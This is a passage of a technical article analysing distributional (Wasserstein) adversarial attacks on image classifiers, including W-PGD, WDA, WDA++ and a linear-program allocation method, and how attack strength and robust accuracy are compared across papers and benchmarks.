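| Attack | Maximum norm, 8/255 | Euclidean norm, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, pointwise | 57.66% | 75.78% |
| W-PGD, cross-entropy, order 2 | 61.32% | 74.62% |
| W-PGD, DLR, order 2 | 79.00% | 78.69% |
| W-PGD, ReDLR, order 2 | 45.46% | 61.69% |

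Without rectification, W-PGD did worse than AutoAttack in three of the four cases. This must be a weakness of W-PGD, since an order-2 attacker could have used AutoAttack's images.

The ordinary DLR loss probably does so badly because it has no upper limit on misclassified images. If the three highest logits are 5, 4.9 and 4.8 and the correct class has a logit of 0, the loss is 25, while the loss on a correctly classified image cannot exceed zero. The gradients are correspondingly large, so a few images that are already far from being classified correctly can take up most of the budget.

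### What W-PGD still wastes

Rectification stops the attack from using its perturbation budget on images that are already misclassified, but not on images it will never manage to flip. Bai and colleagues reason that an effective attack should perturb images more if they are far from the decision boundary. That is right for images the attack has enough budget to flip, but the nearest-first rule leaves the most distant images unperturbed until it has flipped all the others.

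In the ten-image example, the distances to error are 0, 2, 4, 6, 9, 10, 12, 15, 20 and 40 levels. Suppose every correctly classified image has the same gradient size throughout the attack. W-PGD with the rectified loss then moves these images at the same rate, and each stops when it is misclassified. With an order-2 budget of 640 squared levels, the budget runs out when the remaining images have moved about 10.04 levels. By then the images at 2, 4, 6, 9 and 10 levels are also misclassified, and accuracy is 40%.

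The pointwise attack leaves 60% accuracy on these images, and the exact order-2 worst case is 19.15%. W-PGD gets about halfway from the first figure to the second. It uses 403 of the 640 units on the four images that never flip. Real gradient sizes differ, which could make the result better or worse, but the formula does not include how far an image is from being misclassified.

The underlying theory also concerns the mean loss. It assumes that the loss has a Lipschitz constant, which Bai and colleagues note is true of any continuously differentiable loss because pixel values are bounded. The rectified DLR loss, which works best, does not strictly meet this assumption because its denominator goes to zero when three classes tie. The theorem therefore does not guarantee the quality of an attack that uses this loss, but this matters little because anyone can check the attack's results.

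### WDA in its first version: one radius for every image

In October 2025, Le and colleagues replaced the gradient-based shares with equal ones in their Wasserstein distributional attack (WDA). For each image, WDA needs one altered version within κε of the original, with κ = 2 in the main experiments.

The search for each altered picture goes class by class:

1. For every wrong class $j$, compute the gradient of $z_j-z_y$, the difference between that class's logit and the correct class's, and take a step of length α in the direction that raises the difference fastest.
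2. Pull each resulting picture back to within κε of the original if it has gone further.
3. Among these pictures, one for each wrong class, move to the one whose target class has the highest logit.
4. After ten iterations, settle on the current target class and step only towards that class from then on.
5. Return the last picture.

Le and colleagues fix the target class because a search that keeps changing targets can switch back and forth between classes, following whichever looks steepest at each step, without causing a misclassification. AutoAttack's targeted search addresses the same problem with a separate run for each target class. WDA needs less computation than AutoAttack's targeted search on CIFAR-10, but its ten trial iterations still compute a gradient for every wrong class, for a total of 90 gradients per image on CIFAR-10 and 990 on CIFAR-100.

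The rule in step 3 is flawed because it ignores the correct class. Suppose a step towards class A produces a picture with logits of 6 for A and 7 for the correct class, while a step towards class B produces one with logits of 5 for B and 4 for the correct class. WDA moves to A's picture, although B's picture is already misclassified. WDA also returns the last picture of the search, which may be classified correctly even if an earlier one was not. Both faults weaken the attack, so they do not make the published accuracies too low.

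WDA also has settings to tune. In the February 2026 version, Le and colleagues found that a step of 0.2 worked best on one Euclidean-norm network, while steps of 0.01 or less were too small to explore the permitted region in the available iterations. Twenty steps of 0.01 cover at most 0.2, and the usual radius is 0.5. The best value of κ was 2 for some networks and 3 for others.

With κ = 1, WDA is an ordinary pointwise attack, so its search can be tested separately. Le and colleagues added this search to Adaptive Auto Attack and called the combination A³++. On the CIFAR networks they compared, adding the search changed accuracy by at most 0.09 points. The search therefore finds almost nothing within ε that existing attacks miss, and when accuracy is much lower with κ = 2, the cause is the larger radius.

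### The theorem behind WDA

The first two versions of the paper present WDA alongside a theorem on the worst-case mean loss at order 1. For a network of ReLU neurons with no limits on its inputs, the theorem gives

$$\text{ordinary loss}+l\varepsilon\ \le\ \text{worst-case loss}\ \le\ \text{ordinary loss}+L\varepsilon,$$

where $L$ is a Lipschitz constant of the loss and $l$ is the fastest growth in loss that an attacker can sustain over an unlimited distance. The two are equal under certain conditions, and the bound is then exact.

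Le and colleagues prove the lower bound by constructing an attack that moves a small part of one image's weight extremely far away and leaves every other image in place. The weight moves in a direction along which the network stays linear. The loss there grows with the distance, so a tiny weight can raise the mean loss by about $l\varepsilon$.

This attack is the worst for the loss when inputs are unlimited, but it is nearly useless against a classifier of real images. With 10,000 images and a budget of 8 levels, it needs a move of more than 80,000 levels, while real pixel values span only 255. It can also cause at most one additional error in the whole test set.

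WDA uses the theorem only to choose the direction of its steps. The theorem does not justify splitting each image's weight equally, and Le and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting distribution may not be the worst one.

### WDA++: estimating the distances before spending

The February 2026 version added WDA++, which estimates each image's distance to error, then applies the nearest-first rule. It works at orders 1 and 2.

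1. If the classifier already gets an image wrong, set its distance to zero.
2. Otherwise, choose the wrong classes with the highest logits: five on CIFAR-10 and ten on CIFAR-100.
3. Take a trial step towards each of these classes, and move to the picture on which the target class has the largest lead over the correct class. Repeat until the label changes. There is no limit on how far the picture may go.
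4. If the label has not changed after the maximum number of iterations, set the distance to infinity.
5. If it has changed, bisect the last step. Test the midpoint between the last correct picture and the first misclassified one, keep the half in which the label changes, and do this ten times.
6. Record the distance $d_i$ from the original to the misclassified end of the remaining interval.
7. Sort the images by distance and spend the budget in that order.

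Step 3 repairs the first version's selection rule, since it compares leads and not single logits. Step 5 reduces the uncertainty about where the boundary lies to about a thousandth of a step. For the spending, let $B$ be the part of $\varepsilon^p$ that remains when the attack reaches image $i$. The share of that image's weight that it moves is

$$s_i=\min\Big\{1,\ \frac{N B}{d_i^{\,p}}\Big\}.$$

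The attack moves images in full until the remaining budget covers only part of one.

If the estimated distances were exact, WDA++ would reach the worst case that Ho-Nguyen and Wright derived. In practice, the estimates can be too long but never too short, because the search stops at the first error on its path and a nearer one may lie in another direction. Bisecting the last step does not correct for an indirect route in the earlier steps.

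Such errors can make the attack much weaker. If every estimate in the ten-image example were 25% too long, the order-1 attacker would leave 17% accuracy instead of 9.5%, and the order-2 attacker 28.7% instead of 19.15%. The attack weakens more at order 2 because the excess distance is squared. If the search finds no error for an image, the attacker gives that image no budget, however close its nearest error is.

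The published steps also contain no instruction to keep pixel values between 0 and 1. This limit matters more here than for a pointwise attack, because a distributional attack may change an image much more. If the code does not enforce the limit, some of the errors would be on invalid images, and the attack would be stronger than the threat model allows. An evaluator can rule this out by checking the range of pixel values in the saved images.

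### The latest version: a linear program over candidate pictures

In October 2026, Le and colleagues split WDA into two separate steps. It now collects candidate pictures for each test image, from one or more attacks, and then calculates the best way to divide the weight among them. The sources of candidates in their experiments are Auto-PGD, the minimum-margin attack, W-PGD and their own search, which steps and bisects much as WDA++ does.

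For image $i$, let candidate 0 be the original and let candidates $1,\dots,m_i$ be altered versions. Let $c_{ij}$ be the distance from the original to candidate $j$, and let $e_{ij}$ be 1 if the classifier mislabels that candidate and 0 if not. The attacker chooses the weights $w_{ij}$ by solving

$$\max_{w\ge0}\ \sum_{i=1}^N\sum_{j=0}^{m_i}w_{ij}e_{ij}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{j=0}^{m_i}w_{ij}=\frac1N\ \text{ for each } i,\qquad \sum_{i=1}^N\sum_{j=0}^{m_i}w_{ij}\,c_{ij}^{\,p}\le\varepsilon^p.$$

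The equations keep each image's total weight at 1/N, and the inequality enforces the average limit. Because the originals are among the candidates and add nothing to the average, some solution always satisfies these constraints.

A small case shows why pooling candidates helps. Take three images that the classifier labels correctly and an order-1 budget of 8 levels, so the distances can total 24. Two attacks find errors at these distances:

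| Image | Error found by attack P | Error found by attack Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 4 |
| 2 | 9 | none |
| 3 | none | 16 |

With P's candidates alone, the attacker flips two images using 16 units and cannot use the other 8. With Q's candidates alone, the attacker also flips two images, using 20 units. With both sets, the attacker flips the first image using 4 units and the second using 9, and the remaining 11 cover 11/16 of the third flip. Accuracy falls from 33.3% with either set alone to 10.4% with both.

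When the objective is the error count, the only candidate needed for each image is the nearest misclassified one, and the program's solution is the nearest-first rule. The more general form is useful for objectives such as cross-entropy, where a nearby candidate with a moderate loss and a distant one with a high loss may both be worth considering.

### Why at most N + 1 candidates carry weight

There may be hundreds of thousands of candidates, but some optimal solution uses no more than $N+1$ of them. Each of the $N$ images needs at least one candidate to hold its weight, so in that solution at most one image has its weight split between two candidates.

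To see why, suppose an optimal solution splits two images, each between two candidates that use different amounts of the perturbation budget. The attacker can shift a little weight to the candidate that uses more for one image and to the candidate that uses less for the other, keeping the total unchanged. The objective changes in proportion to the amount shifted. If it changed at all, either this shift or its reverse would raise it, which is impossible at an optimum. The objective must therefore stay constant, and the attacker can continue until one of the four weights reaches zero. Repeating this removes every split but one, and a similar exchange deals with an image split among three candidates.

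In the three-image case, the solution uses four pictures: one altered version each of the first two images, and both the original and an altered version of the third. On a CIFAR test set, the solution would use at most 10,001 pictures. The first version of WDA used 20,000 because it split every image, but the extra pictures did not make the attack stronger.

### What the program guarantees

Any weights that satisfy the constraints describe an altered test set within Wasserstein distance ε of the original. This is because the weights specify one way to turn one set into the other, and the Wasserstein distance is the minimum over all such ways. The error rate the program finds is therefore a valid lower bound on the worst-case error rate, and the corresponding accuracy is an upper bound on Wasserstein robust accuracy. This holds even if the candidates are poor, as long as they are valid images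 and the evaluator measures their distances correctly.

Adding candidates cannot weaken the result, because the program can give them zero weight. AutoAttack has the same property under the pointwise limit. Additional steps can weaken W-PGD, because a step can perturb an image that will never be misclassified, and the shrinking that follows can undo a misclassification of another image.

At order ∞, the program cannot put weight on any candidate further than ε from its original image. The images then share no constraint, so the program counts errors exactly as an ordinary pointwise evaluation does. The same set of candidates can therefore give the results for orders 1, 2 and ∞, and Le and colleagues report the same running time for all three.

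### Making candidates cheaper

Most pointwise attacks don't penalize distance from the original image within the allowed radius, so they often return images near the edge of that radius. When the limit is on the average distance, any distance beyond what is needed to cause a misclassification wastes budget.

Le and colleagues therefore apply 12 rounds of bisection between each misclassified candidate and its original. For a candidate 16 levels away, this locates a boundary crossing to within about 0.004 levels. The straight line between the two images may cross the boundary more than once, and a closer error may lie in another direction, so the result is only an upper bound on the distance to the nearest error.

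Bisection changes even the pointwise results for W-PGD, lowering mean accuracy at order ∞ by one to two points. For the two forms of Auto-PGD and the minimum-margin attack, the change is at most 0.03 points. W-PGD is affected more because it lets individual images move beyond ε, where they do not count at order ∞, and bisection brings some of them back within ε. The other attacks have already searched within that radius for the same errors.

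### Choosing the objective

Le and colleagues use the error count as the objective when they report accuracy. One of their proofs shows how misleading cross-entropy could be even if an attacker maximised it perfectly.

Their construction, shown here with illustrative numbers, needs only one test image and two classifiers for ten classes. The first classifier is correct and almost certain everywhere except at a single picture just beyond ε, at a distance of ε/0.99 from the test image. There it gives one wrong class a slightly higher probability than the correct class, and its loss is about 0.7. At order 1, an attacker can move 99% of the test image's weight to that picture, which produces an error rate of 99% and a mean loss of about 0.7. The second classifier gives all ten classes almost equal probability at every picture, with the correct class slightly ahead. Its loss is always about 2.3,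 but no attack can make it wrong.

The first classifier looks much safer when judged by worst-case cross-entropy. Le and colleagues prove that such pairs of classifiers exist for every radius and every order, including ∞, and that the error rate of the classifier with the lower loss can be arbitrarily close to 100%. These classifiers are artificial functions, not trained networks, so the proof does not show how often worst-case cross-entropy ranks classifiers wrongly in practice.

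Keeping the error count as the objective also shows how much it helps to allocate the perturbation budget well. On a ResNet-18 by Sehwag and colleagues, W-PGD run directly at order 2 left 46.71% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the linear program, using candidates from W-PGD, left 31.42%. Some of that drop probably comes from finding candidates with a larger search budget, but much of it likely comes from no longer using the perturbation budget on images that the network still labels correctly.

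## How attack strength is compared across papers

In February 2026, Le and colleagues published eleven accuracies under attack for one CIFAR-10 network, ranging from 23.81% to 72.67%. The network is a WRN-28-10 (a 28-layer "wide" residual network) that Zekai Wang and colleagues trained in 2023. All the attacks used ε = 8/255 in the maximum norm.

| Attack | Limit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 92.44% |
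| WDA, κ = 2 | average, order 2 | 72.67% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | each image | 70.24% |
| Auto-PGD, DLR | each image | 68.24% |
| WDA, κ = 1 | each image | 67.60% |
| AutoAttack | each image | 67.31% |
| A³, with its own search or WDA's | each image | 67.17% |
| WDA, κ = 2 | average, order 1 | 60.96% |
| W-PGD | average, order 2 | 52.03% |
| WDA++ | average, order 2 | 36.91% |
| WDA++ | average, order 1 | 23.81% |

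One attack is stronger than another only if it finds more errors when the rest of the test is the same. The attacks had different limits, and the papers also differ in other ways, so the lowest accuracy figure does not identify the strongest attack.

### The allowed changes

The strength of two attacks can be compared only if they use the same norm, radius and order. For example, on the same network with the same radius ε, WDA with κ = 2 is 6.35 points stronger than AutoAttack at order 1 but 5.36 points weaker at order 2.

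Even rounding the radius can affect a comparison. Liang, Liang and colleagues, in *Implications of Solution Patterns on Adversarial Robustness*, give the usual maximum-norm radius as 0.03, while RobustBench uses 8/255, or about 0.0314. An attack actually run at 0.03 could change each pixel value by only 7.65 brightness levels instead of eight. Wang's network loses about 25 points of accuracy over the first eight levels. If it loses them evenly, the missing 0.35 of a level would raise its measured accuracy by about 1.1 points, which is several times the largest improvement any later attack has made over AutoAttack on this network.

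### What the percentage counts

"Attack success rate" has at least two meanings. Dong and colleagues count successes only among images that the classifier labels correctly before the attack. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, divide by all the images and treat those misclassified before the attack as successes at distance zero. For AutoAttack on Wang's network, the same altered images give a success rate of 27.2% under the first definition and 32.7% under the second.

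Under a pointwise limit, anyone who knows the clean accuracy can convert between results for all images and results for only the initially correct ones. This conversion fails under an average limit, because the attacker can use a misclassified image's share of the budget on the other images. In the ten-image example, the distances to error are 0, 2, 4, 6, 9, 10, 12, 15, 20 and 40 levels, and an order-1 budget of 8 gives the attacker 80 levels in total. After the attack, 10.6% of the nine initially correct images are still classified correctly. If the evaluator drops the misclassified image before the attack, the attacker has only 72 levels, and 14.4% of the same nine are still classified correctly.

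Some papers report the median distance to error instead, which can reverse the ranking of two defences. Dong and colleagues attacked two CIFAR-10 defences with BIM, which is PGD without a random start. One defence averages predictions over random noise, and the other trains for certification. The noise-based defence had the larger median distance, 0.018 against 0.016, but the lower accuracy at 8/255, 23.5% against 34.3%. The certified network classifies only 66.3% of clean images correctly, so it takes few additional errors for half the images to be wrong, but its accuracy falls slowly as the perturbation grows.

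### Which images

Wang's network's accuracy under AutoAttack differs from its accuracy under A³ by 0.14 points, or 14 images out of 10,000. If A³ breaks every image that AutoAttack breaks plus 14 more, it is clearly the stronger attack on that test set, even though each accuracy has a standard error of about half a point. On a random subset of 1,000 images, the expected difference is 1.4 images, which is too small to rank the attacks.

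Comparing one paper's robust accuracy on a subset with another's on the full test set is less reliable than comparing results on the same images. The standard error for 1,000 images is about 1.5 percentage points, and the sampling errors don't cancel when the images differ.

### Computation

Iteration counts are a poor measure of how much computation an attack uses. In the February experiments, WDA ran for 20 iterations and Auto-PGD, at its default settings, ran for 100. But because WDA begins by trying every wrong class, it computes about 100 gradients per image on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on CIFAR-100. On a CIFAR-100 network by Wang and colleagues, WDA computed about ten times as many gradients as Auto-PGD with DLR but lowered accuracy only about half a point further, to 39.12% rather than 39.66%.

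Comparing running times avoids this problem only when the attacks run on the same hardware. Le and colleagues used two types of graphics processor in February, so a reader would also need to know which type each attack ran on.

### One attack or several

Comparing an ensemble with a single attack favours the ensemble. On another WRN-28-10, by Yuancheng Xu and colleagues, the three individual pointwise attacks reduced accuracy to between 66.39% and 69.00%, while the AutoAttack ensemble reduced it to 63.89%. A new attack may therefore be the strongest single attack even if it loses to AutoAttack. A new ensemble may also beat an older single attack even if it only combines existing attacks.

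Liang and colleagues conclude that a reliable evaluation needs attacks that produce many different patterns of perturbation. They measured how widely each perturbation is spread over an image by dividing the sum of its absolute changes by its Euclidean length. For a CIFAR image, this ratio is 1 if only one value changes and about 55 if all 3,072 change equally. On 500 ImageNet images, the ratio depended on the loss and the search method as well as the norm. However, the network they tested had no adversarial training, and every attack on it succeeded. The results therefore show that attacks find different errors on the same image, but not that one attack breaks images that another cannot.

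### The same network

"WRN-28-10" is an architecture, and in the February results the name covers three CIFAR-10 networks trained for the maximum norm, with accuracies under AutoAttack of 67.73%, 67.31% and 63.89%. Comparing clean accuracy is a quick way to check whether two papers attacked the same weights. The ResNet-18 by Sehwag and colleagues has 84.59% clean accuracy and 55.54% under AutoAttack in both the February and October versions of Le and colleagues' paper, so its results are almost certainly comparable between them.

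Preprocessing can change the attack radius without anyone noticing. Many networks first subtract a mean from each pixel value and divide by a standard deviation of about 0.25 on CIFAR-10. If an attack applies the limit of 8/255 after this step, it can change the actual image by only about two brightness levels instead of eight. Robust accuracy would then be far too high, while clean accuracy would look normal.

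### Where 43 points of accuracy went

AutoAttack leaves Wang's network with 67.31% accuracy, and WDA++ at order 1 leaves it with 23.81%. The total fall of 43.50 points splits as follows:

| Change | Accuracy | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack to the best pointwise ensemble | 67.31% → 67.17% | 0.14 points |
| Limit on each image to average limit, order 2 | 67.17% → 36.91% | 30.26 points |
| Order 2 to order 1 | 36.91% → 23.81% | 13.10 points |

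Better search within the fixed radius accounts for about 0.3% of the fall. This is a minimum, because any errors that every attack missed would also belong in the first row. Xia and colleagues divide missed errors into those missed because the attack maximises the wrong loss and those missed because it fails to find the maximum. On this network, the two kinds together total 14 known images.

The other 43.36 points came with the change of limit. That leaves open whether WDA++ is also a better attack than its predecessors, and the published figures contain enough to check. With κ = 2, WDA's reported accuracy is the average of the clean accuracy and the pointwise accuracy at a larger radius, which is 2ε at order 1 and √2ε at order 2. Doubling the reported figure and subtracting the clean accuracy therefore gives the accuracy at that radius:

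$$A(2\varepsilon)\approx 2(60.96)-92.44=29.48\%,\qquad A(\sqrt2\,\varepsilon)\approx 2(72.67)-92.44=52.90\%.$$

With 92.44% at radius zero and 67.17% at ε, this gives four points on the network's robustness curve. Joining them with straight lines and flipping the nearest images first gives an order-2 accuracy of about 29%, about eight points lower than under WDA++. At order 1, lowering accuracy to 29.48% takes about 70% of the budget. Even if every further image needed a change of 4ε, the rest of the budget would lower accuracy to about 22%. If they needed smaller changes, accuracy would fall further, perhaps to 17%.

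These are estimates, because the distances between the four points are unknown and the published steps for WDA do not keep pixel values between 0 and 1. But they suggest that the change of limit can explain the whole fall. It seems that dividing the budget well, using errors the simpler WDA had already found, would have worked somewhat better than WDA++.

### What to test a distributional attack against

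A fair test compares a distributional attack with another attack under the same Wasserstein limit. In the February results, that means comparing WDA++ with W-PGD at order 2. WDA++ reduces accuracy to 36.91% and W-PGD to 52.03%, so WDA++ is the stronger attack by 15 points. Its 30-point lead over A³ doesn't show that it is stronger, because A³ had to keep every image within ε.

The other fair test is to apply the nearest-first rule to the distances found by a minimum-distance attack such as FAB. A new distributional attack improves on existing minimum-distance attacks only if it lowers accuracy further than this does.

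In October 2026, Le and colleagues ran a comparison that largely meets these conditions. They used the same linear program to divide the budget for every attack, so any differences came from the candidate images.

### How far the searches reach

Le and colleagues' nearby-error search takes 16 steps of ε/4, so it can move an image by up to 4ε. They ran the rival attacks at both ε and 4ε. Without the 4ε run, the comparison would have been meaningless, because candidates within ε cannot flip the classification of an image whose nearest error is more than ε away. Accuracy under the ε-limited attacks would have stayed at its pointwise level however large the budget.

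Even with equal outer limits, the searches are unequal at smaller distances. On Wang's network, the estimates above put the furthest images the attacker can use at around 2ε at order 2 and beyond 2ε at order 1. The nearby-error search checks for an error every quarter of ε up to that distance. Nothing in a rival attack run at 4ε favors staying close to the original image, and it relies on bisection afterwards to shorten the change.

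Suppose the misclassified point nearest to an image is 1.5ε away. The rival attack finds no error at ε. At 4ε it finds one in another direction, and bisection reduces its distance to 2.2ε. This result overestimates the distance needed to change the prediction by 47% (order 1) and the squared distance by 115% (order 2). A run at 2ε might have found the nearer error.

In Le and colleagues' tests, bisection alone changed the accuracies measured with rival attacks by 3 to 20 points. A comparison in which only one attack bisects its results would therefore be weak evidence of which search is better. Giving the rival attacks several intermediate radii would probably lower the measured accuracies again. Cinà and colleagues did something close to this when they searched for the smallest radius at which each fixed-radius attack succeeds. With that search added, Auto-PGD was among the best attacks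 at finding small changes in the maximum norm.

The ranking of attacks also depends on the order. On an ImageNet ResNet-18 at 4/255, the minimum-margin attack left 25.66% under the pointwise limit, and the nearby-error search left 26.80%. At order 2, the nearby-error search was stronger, leaving 2.65% compared with 5.73% for the minimum-margin attack. The best attack for finding any error within a fixed radius may therefore not be the best for finding close ones.

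At order 1 on the CIFAR-100 ResNet-18, the nearby-error search left 2.03% accuracy, while the candidates from W-PGD left 0.00%. W-PGD must therefore have found an error for every image within the budget, a mean distance of ε. The accuracy remaining after the nearby-error search, equivalent to 203 images, probably comes from images on which it found no error within 4ε. W-PGD can go further on individual images because its 4ε is an average. Running more steps would show whether the nearby-error search did worse only because of its range.

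This problem should mainly affect weak networks. Flipping 1% of the images at a distance of 4ε uses 4% of the budget at order 1 and 16% at order 2. On stronger networks, the attacker therefore runs out of budget before reaching such images. On weak networks, the last few points of accuracy may reflect only where the search stopped.

### Why a higher loss does not mean a stronger attack

Some comparisons use the loss that an attack reaches instead of the errors it causes. Xia and colleagues give a small network for which this fails even when the search is perfect. The input is a pair of numbers $(a,b)$, and the three class scores are

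$$z_0=0.2a+0.8b,\qquad z_1=0.9a+0.4b,\qquad z_2=0.3a+0.9b.$$

Suppose the input (−0.5, 0.4) has the correct label class 0, and an attacker can change each number by up to 0.1. The highest cross-entropy in the permitted square is 0.978, at (−0.4, 0.3), where the network still predicts class 0. At (−0.4, 0.5) the cross-entropy is only 0.967, but the network predicts class 2. An attack that maximises cross-entropy perfectly would therefore make the network appear robust on this input, while an attack that compares the two highest class scores would find the error.

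Ranking classifiers by their worst-case cross-entropy has a similar flaw. Consider two classifiers and 100 test images, and for each image take the permitted version with the highest loss:

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Images misclassified at that version | 40 | 20 |
| Probability of the correct class on those images | 0.45 | 0.01 |
| Probability of the correct class on the others | 0.90 | 0.60 |
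| Mean worst-case cross-entropy | 0.38 | 1.33 |
| Robust accuracy | 60% | 80% |

Classifier B makes half as many errors as classifier A but has more than three times the loss, because cross-entropy heavily penalises its confidence on the 20 images it gets wrong. Classifier A gets 40 images wrong, each by a narrow margin.

Le and colleagues used artificial classifiers to prove that the two measures can rank a pair of classifiers in opposite orders, and they found pairs of trained CIFAR-10 networks for which this happens. They found too few pairs to show how common such reversals are.

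A misclassified image has a correct-class probability of at most one half, so its cross-entropy is at least log 2, or about 0.693. The robust error rate therefore cannot exceed the worst-case mean cross-entropy divided by 0.693. For classifier A, this bound is 55%, compared with a true rate of 40%. A very low worst-case loss would prove that a classifier is robust, but a low loss under one particular attack would not, because a better attack might find a higher loss.

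### Reporting the whole curve

Dong and colleagues proposed reporting two curves instead of a single accuracy. The first, the robustness curve, plots accuracy against perturbation radius. If an attack finds minimum distances, the evaluator only has to count how many of those distances fall below each radius. For a fixed-radius attack, the evaluator searches for the smallest radius at which it succeeds on each image. The second curve plots accuracy against the number of iterations or queries at a fixed radius, which shows whether accuracy had levelled off or the attack would have found more errors if run longer.

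In one set of CIFAR-10 results, TRADES had higher accuracy than ordinary adversarial training at radii of 8/255 and 0.05, but lower accuracy at 0.15. Testing at a single radius would miss this reversal. However, a radius of 0.15 is about 38 brightness levels on a 0–255 scale, which is enough to change a picture visibly, so the reversal matters only to someone who cares about changes that large.

Liang and colleagues go further and call robust accuracy at a preset radius a bad measure, preferring each image's distance to error. These distances can expose a badly chosen limit. An earlier team had set a limit of 0.5 on a "perceptual" distance, which compares the internal features that a neural network computes from two images. Liang and colleagues found distances to error far below this limit for all 85 images they tested. A competent attack would therefore leave 0% accuracy at the limit, and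 this network would score the same as a much worse one.

They also argue that distances are more reliable because the smallest distance has only one value, while many different perturbations may cause an error within a radius. This is true of the exact distance, but a search can still overestimate it.

A list of the distance for each numbered image would be more useful than a curve. A reader could draw the curve from the list, and could also combine attacks from different papers by taking the smaller distance for each image. Curves can't be combined this way because they don't show which images failed. If two attacks each leave 60% accuracy, together they could leave anything from 20% to 60%. For a CIFAR test set, the list would hold only 10,000 numbers per network and norm.

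### AttackBench's score

Cinà and colleagues object that readers have to judge Dong and colleagues' curves by eye, and that curves for networks with different clean accuracies are hard to compare. Their own benchmark, AttackBench, turns each curve into a number. It covers 102 implementations of 20 attacks, because several software libraries contain their own versions of the same attack.

Each attack implementation may use at most 2,000 forward and backward passes through the network per image. The benchmark counts the passes itself, stops the attack when they run out, and keeps the closest misclassified image found, even if the attack's own code would have returned a later, worse one. For each image, it then takes the smallest distance that any implementation found. Together, these distances represent a hypothetical best attack, which is used as the reference.

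Let $S_a$ be the area under the robustness curve that attack $a$ produces, and $S_*$ the area under the reference curve. Both areas run from zero to $\varepsilon_0$, the radius at which the reference attack reduces accuracy to zero. With $\rho$ for clean accuracy, the score for one network is

$$\xi_a=\frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0-S_a}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0-S_*}.$$

Cinà and colleagues score each attack on each network by its local optimality, which is 1 if the attack matches the smallest known distance on every image and 0 if it finds no errors within $\varepsilon_0$. They average this score over the networks to get global optimality, which determines the ranking.

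The reference area $S_*$ is the mean of the smallest known distances to error. Suppose a classifier labels three images correctly and these distances are 4, 8 and 12 levels, so $S_*$ is 8. An attack that finds errors at 5, 8 and 16 levels has an area of 8.33, since distances above 12 count as 12. Its score is (12 − 8.33)/(12 − 8), or about 92%.

In the maximum norm on CIFAR-10, targeted Auto-PGD scored 97.6% and untargeted Auto-PGD 97.5%, ahead of the next attack at 94.6%. No attack reached 100% in any norm, so combining attacks still finds closer errors than any single attack. In the Euclidean norm, the DDN attack matched Auto-PGD's score of 92.9% but took 278 seconds, while Auto-PGD took 709.

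Differences between implementations could be larger than differences between attacks. In the maximum norm on CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD scored 97.5% with its original code but 77.5% in the ART library. By default, ART restarts the search from five random points and the original code uses only one, so ART runs out of passes before trying smaller radii. On ImageNet, the original code scored 39.1% and a version in another library scored 97%. Cinà and colleagues observed that the original used cross-entropy and the other version used the DLR loss. A paper that reports beating Auto-PGD should therefore specify which implementation and loss it used.

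The score is less suited to judging attacks at one radius, because it gives equal weight to every distance up to $\varepsilon_0$. The most resistant image determines $\varepsilon_0$, so a single such image can raise every attack's score. If the example had a fourth image, with an error at 60 levels that both the attack and the reference find, the attack's score would rise from 92% to 97%, although it would do no better on the first three images.

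The reference attack can also be wrong. All 102 implementations use gradients, and an error that they all miss does not affect the scores. A high score means that an attack does nearly as well as the other gradient-based attacks combined on five CIFAR-10 and four ImageNet networks, but it does not measure how close any of them comes to the true distances.

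## Whether an average limit describes a real threat, and evidence that robustness is understated

Le and colleagues' largest reductions in accuracy come from changing the limit. There are two arguments that an average limit describes something worth guarding against, one about mathematical guarantees and the other about future data.

### The argument from certificates

A Lipschitz certificate is a proved ceiling on the loss that an attacker can cause. Le and colleagues start from the standard one, in which $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of the loss:

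$$\sup_{Q:\,W_1(P,Q)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb E_Q[\ell]\ \le\ \mathbb E_P[\ell]+L\varepsilon .$$

Because the ceiling covers the whole order-1 set, Le and colleagues conclude that attacks should search all of it too.

That justifies using an order-1 attack to test how tight an order-1 certificate is, but it is weak evidence that pointwise accuracy is too high. The same ceiling holds for pointwise attackers. *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) proves, without needing a distribution, that $\ell(x+a)\le\ell(x)+L\varepsilon$ for any single image and any perturbation $a$ within ε, and averaging over the test set gives the same right-hand side. Because the bound holds under both limits, it is not a reason to choose one over the other.

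The mathematics does not single out order 1 either. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization and Variation Regularization* (2017) proves the order-1 bound and versions for higher orders, in which an average gradient size replaces $L$ in the main term. Some guarantees hold only under the pointwise limit. For example, *Does Order Matter* (2026) bounds the mean squared error of a real-valued function after an attack by the mean of $(|r_i|+L\varepsilon)^2$, where $r_i$ is the error on example $i$ before the attack. If every $r_i$ is zero and $L\varepsilon$ is 0.1, the bound is 0.01. An order-1 attacker could move a tenth of the examples ten times as far, cause an error of 1 on each, and reach a mean squared error of 0.1.

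A gap between a certificate and an attack may also come from the certificate's Lipschitz constant $L$ rather than from the attacker's limit. Le and colleagues show that such certificates can be loose, using an example with a single data point at $x=2$ and a loss equal to $|x|$ up to 1 and $\tfrac12|x|+\tfrac12$ beyond. The Lipschitz constant is 1, so the certificate allows the loss to rise by ε, but the worst order-1 attacker can raise it by only ε/2. A pointwise attacker who moves the point to $2+\varepsilon$ also gains ε/2, so the whole gap in this example comes from $L$. They note that for deep networks, the constants that are quick to compute are typically loose as well.

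Many certificates apply to one image at a time. For example, if the correct class leads by 2 logits and that lead can change by at most 0.2 per brightness level, no error can exist within 10 levels. These proofs concern the same pointwise limit as AutoAttack, so an average limit is not needed to make the two match.

### Uncertainty about future data

Bai and colleagues have a different motive, drawn from economics. They distinguish risk, which is randomness designed into a procedure, from "Knightian uncertainty", which here is uncertainty about how well a dataset describes reality. They use a Wasserstein ball around the dataset to represent all the realities it might be a sample of.

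They turn this into a guarantee about unseen data. Let $D$ be the unknown distribution that both the training and test images come from.

1. With some probability, the training set lies within Wasserstein distance ε of $D$, and so does the test set.
2. By the triangle inequality, the two sets are then within 2ε of each other.
3. The test set is therefore one of the distributions in the ball of radius 2ε around the training set, so accuracy on it cannot be lower than the worst accuracy in that ball.

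For the last step, Bai and colleagues use an approximate lower bound on the worst accuracy, which is valid for small ε and quick to compute. A finite order suits this argument better than the pointwise limit because a new photograph is not a slightly altered copy of an old one, and a pointwise limit would have to cover the worst-matched pair of photographs in the two sets.

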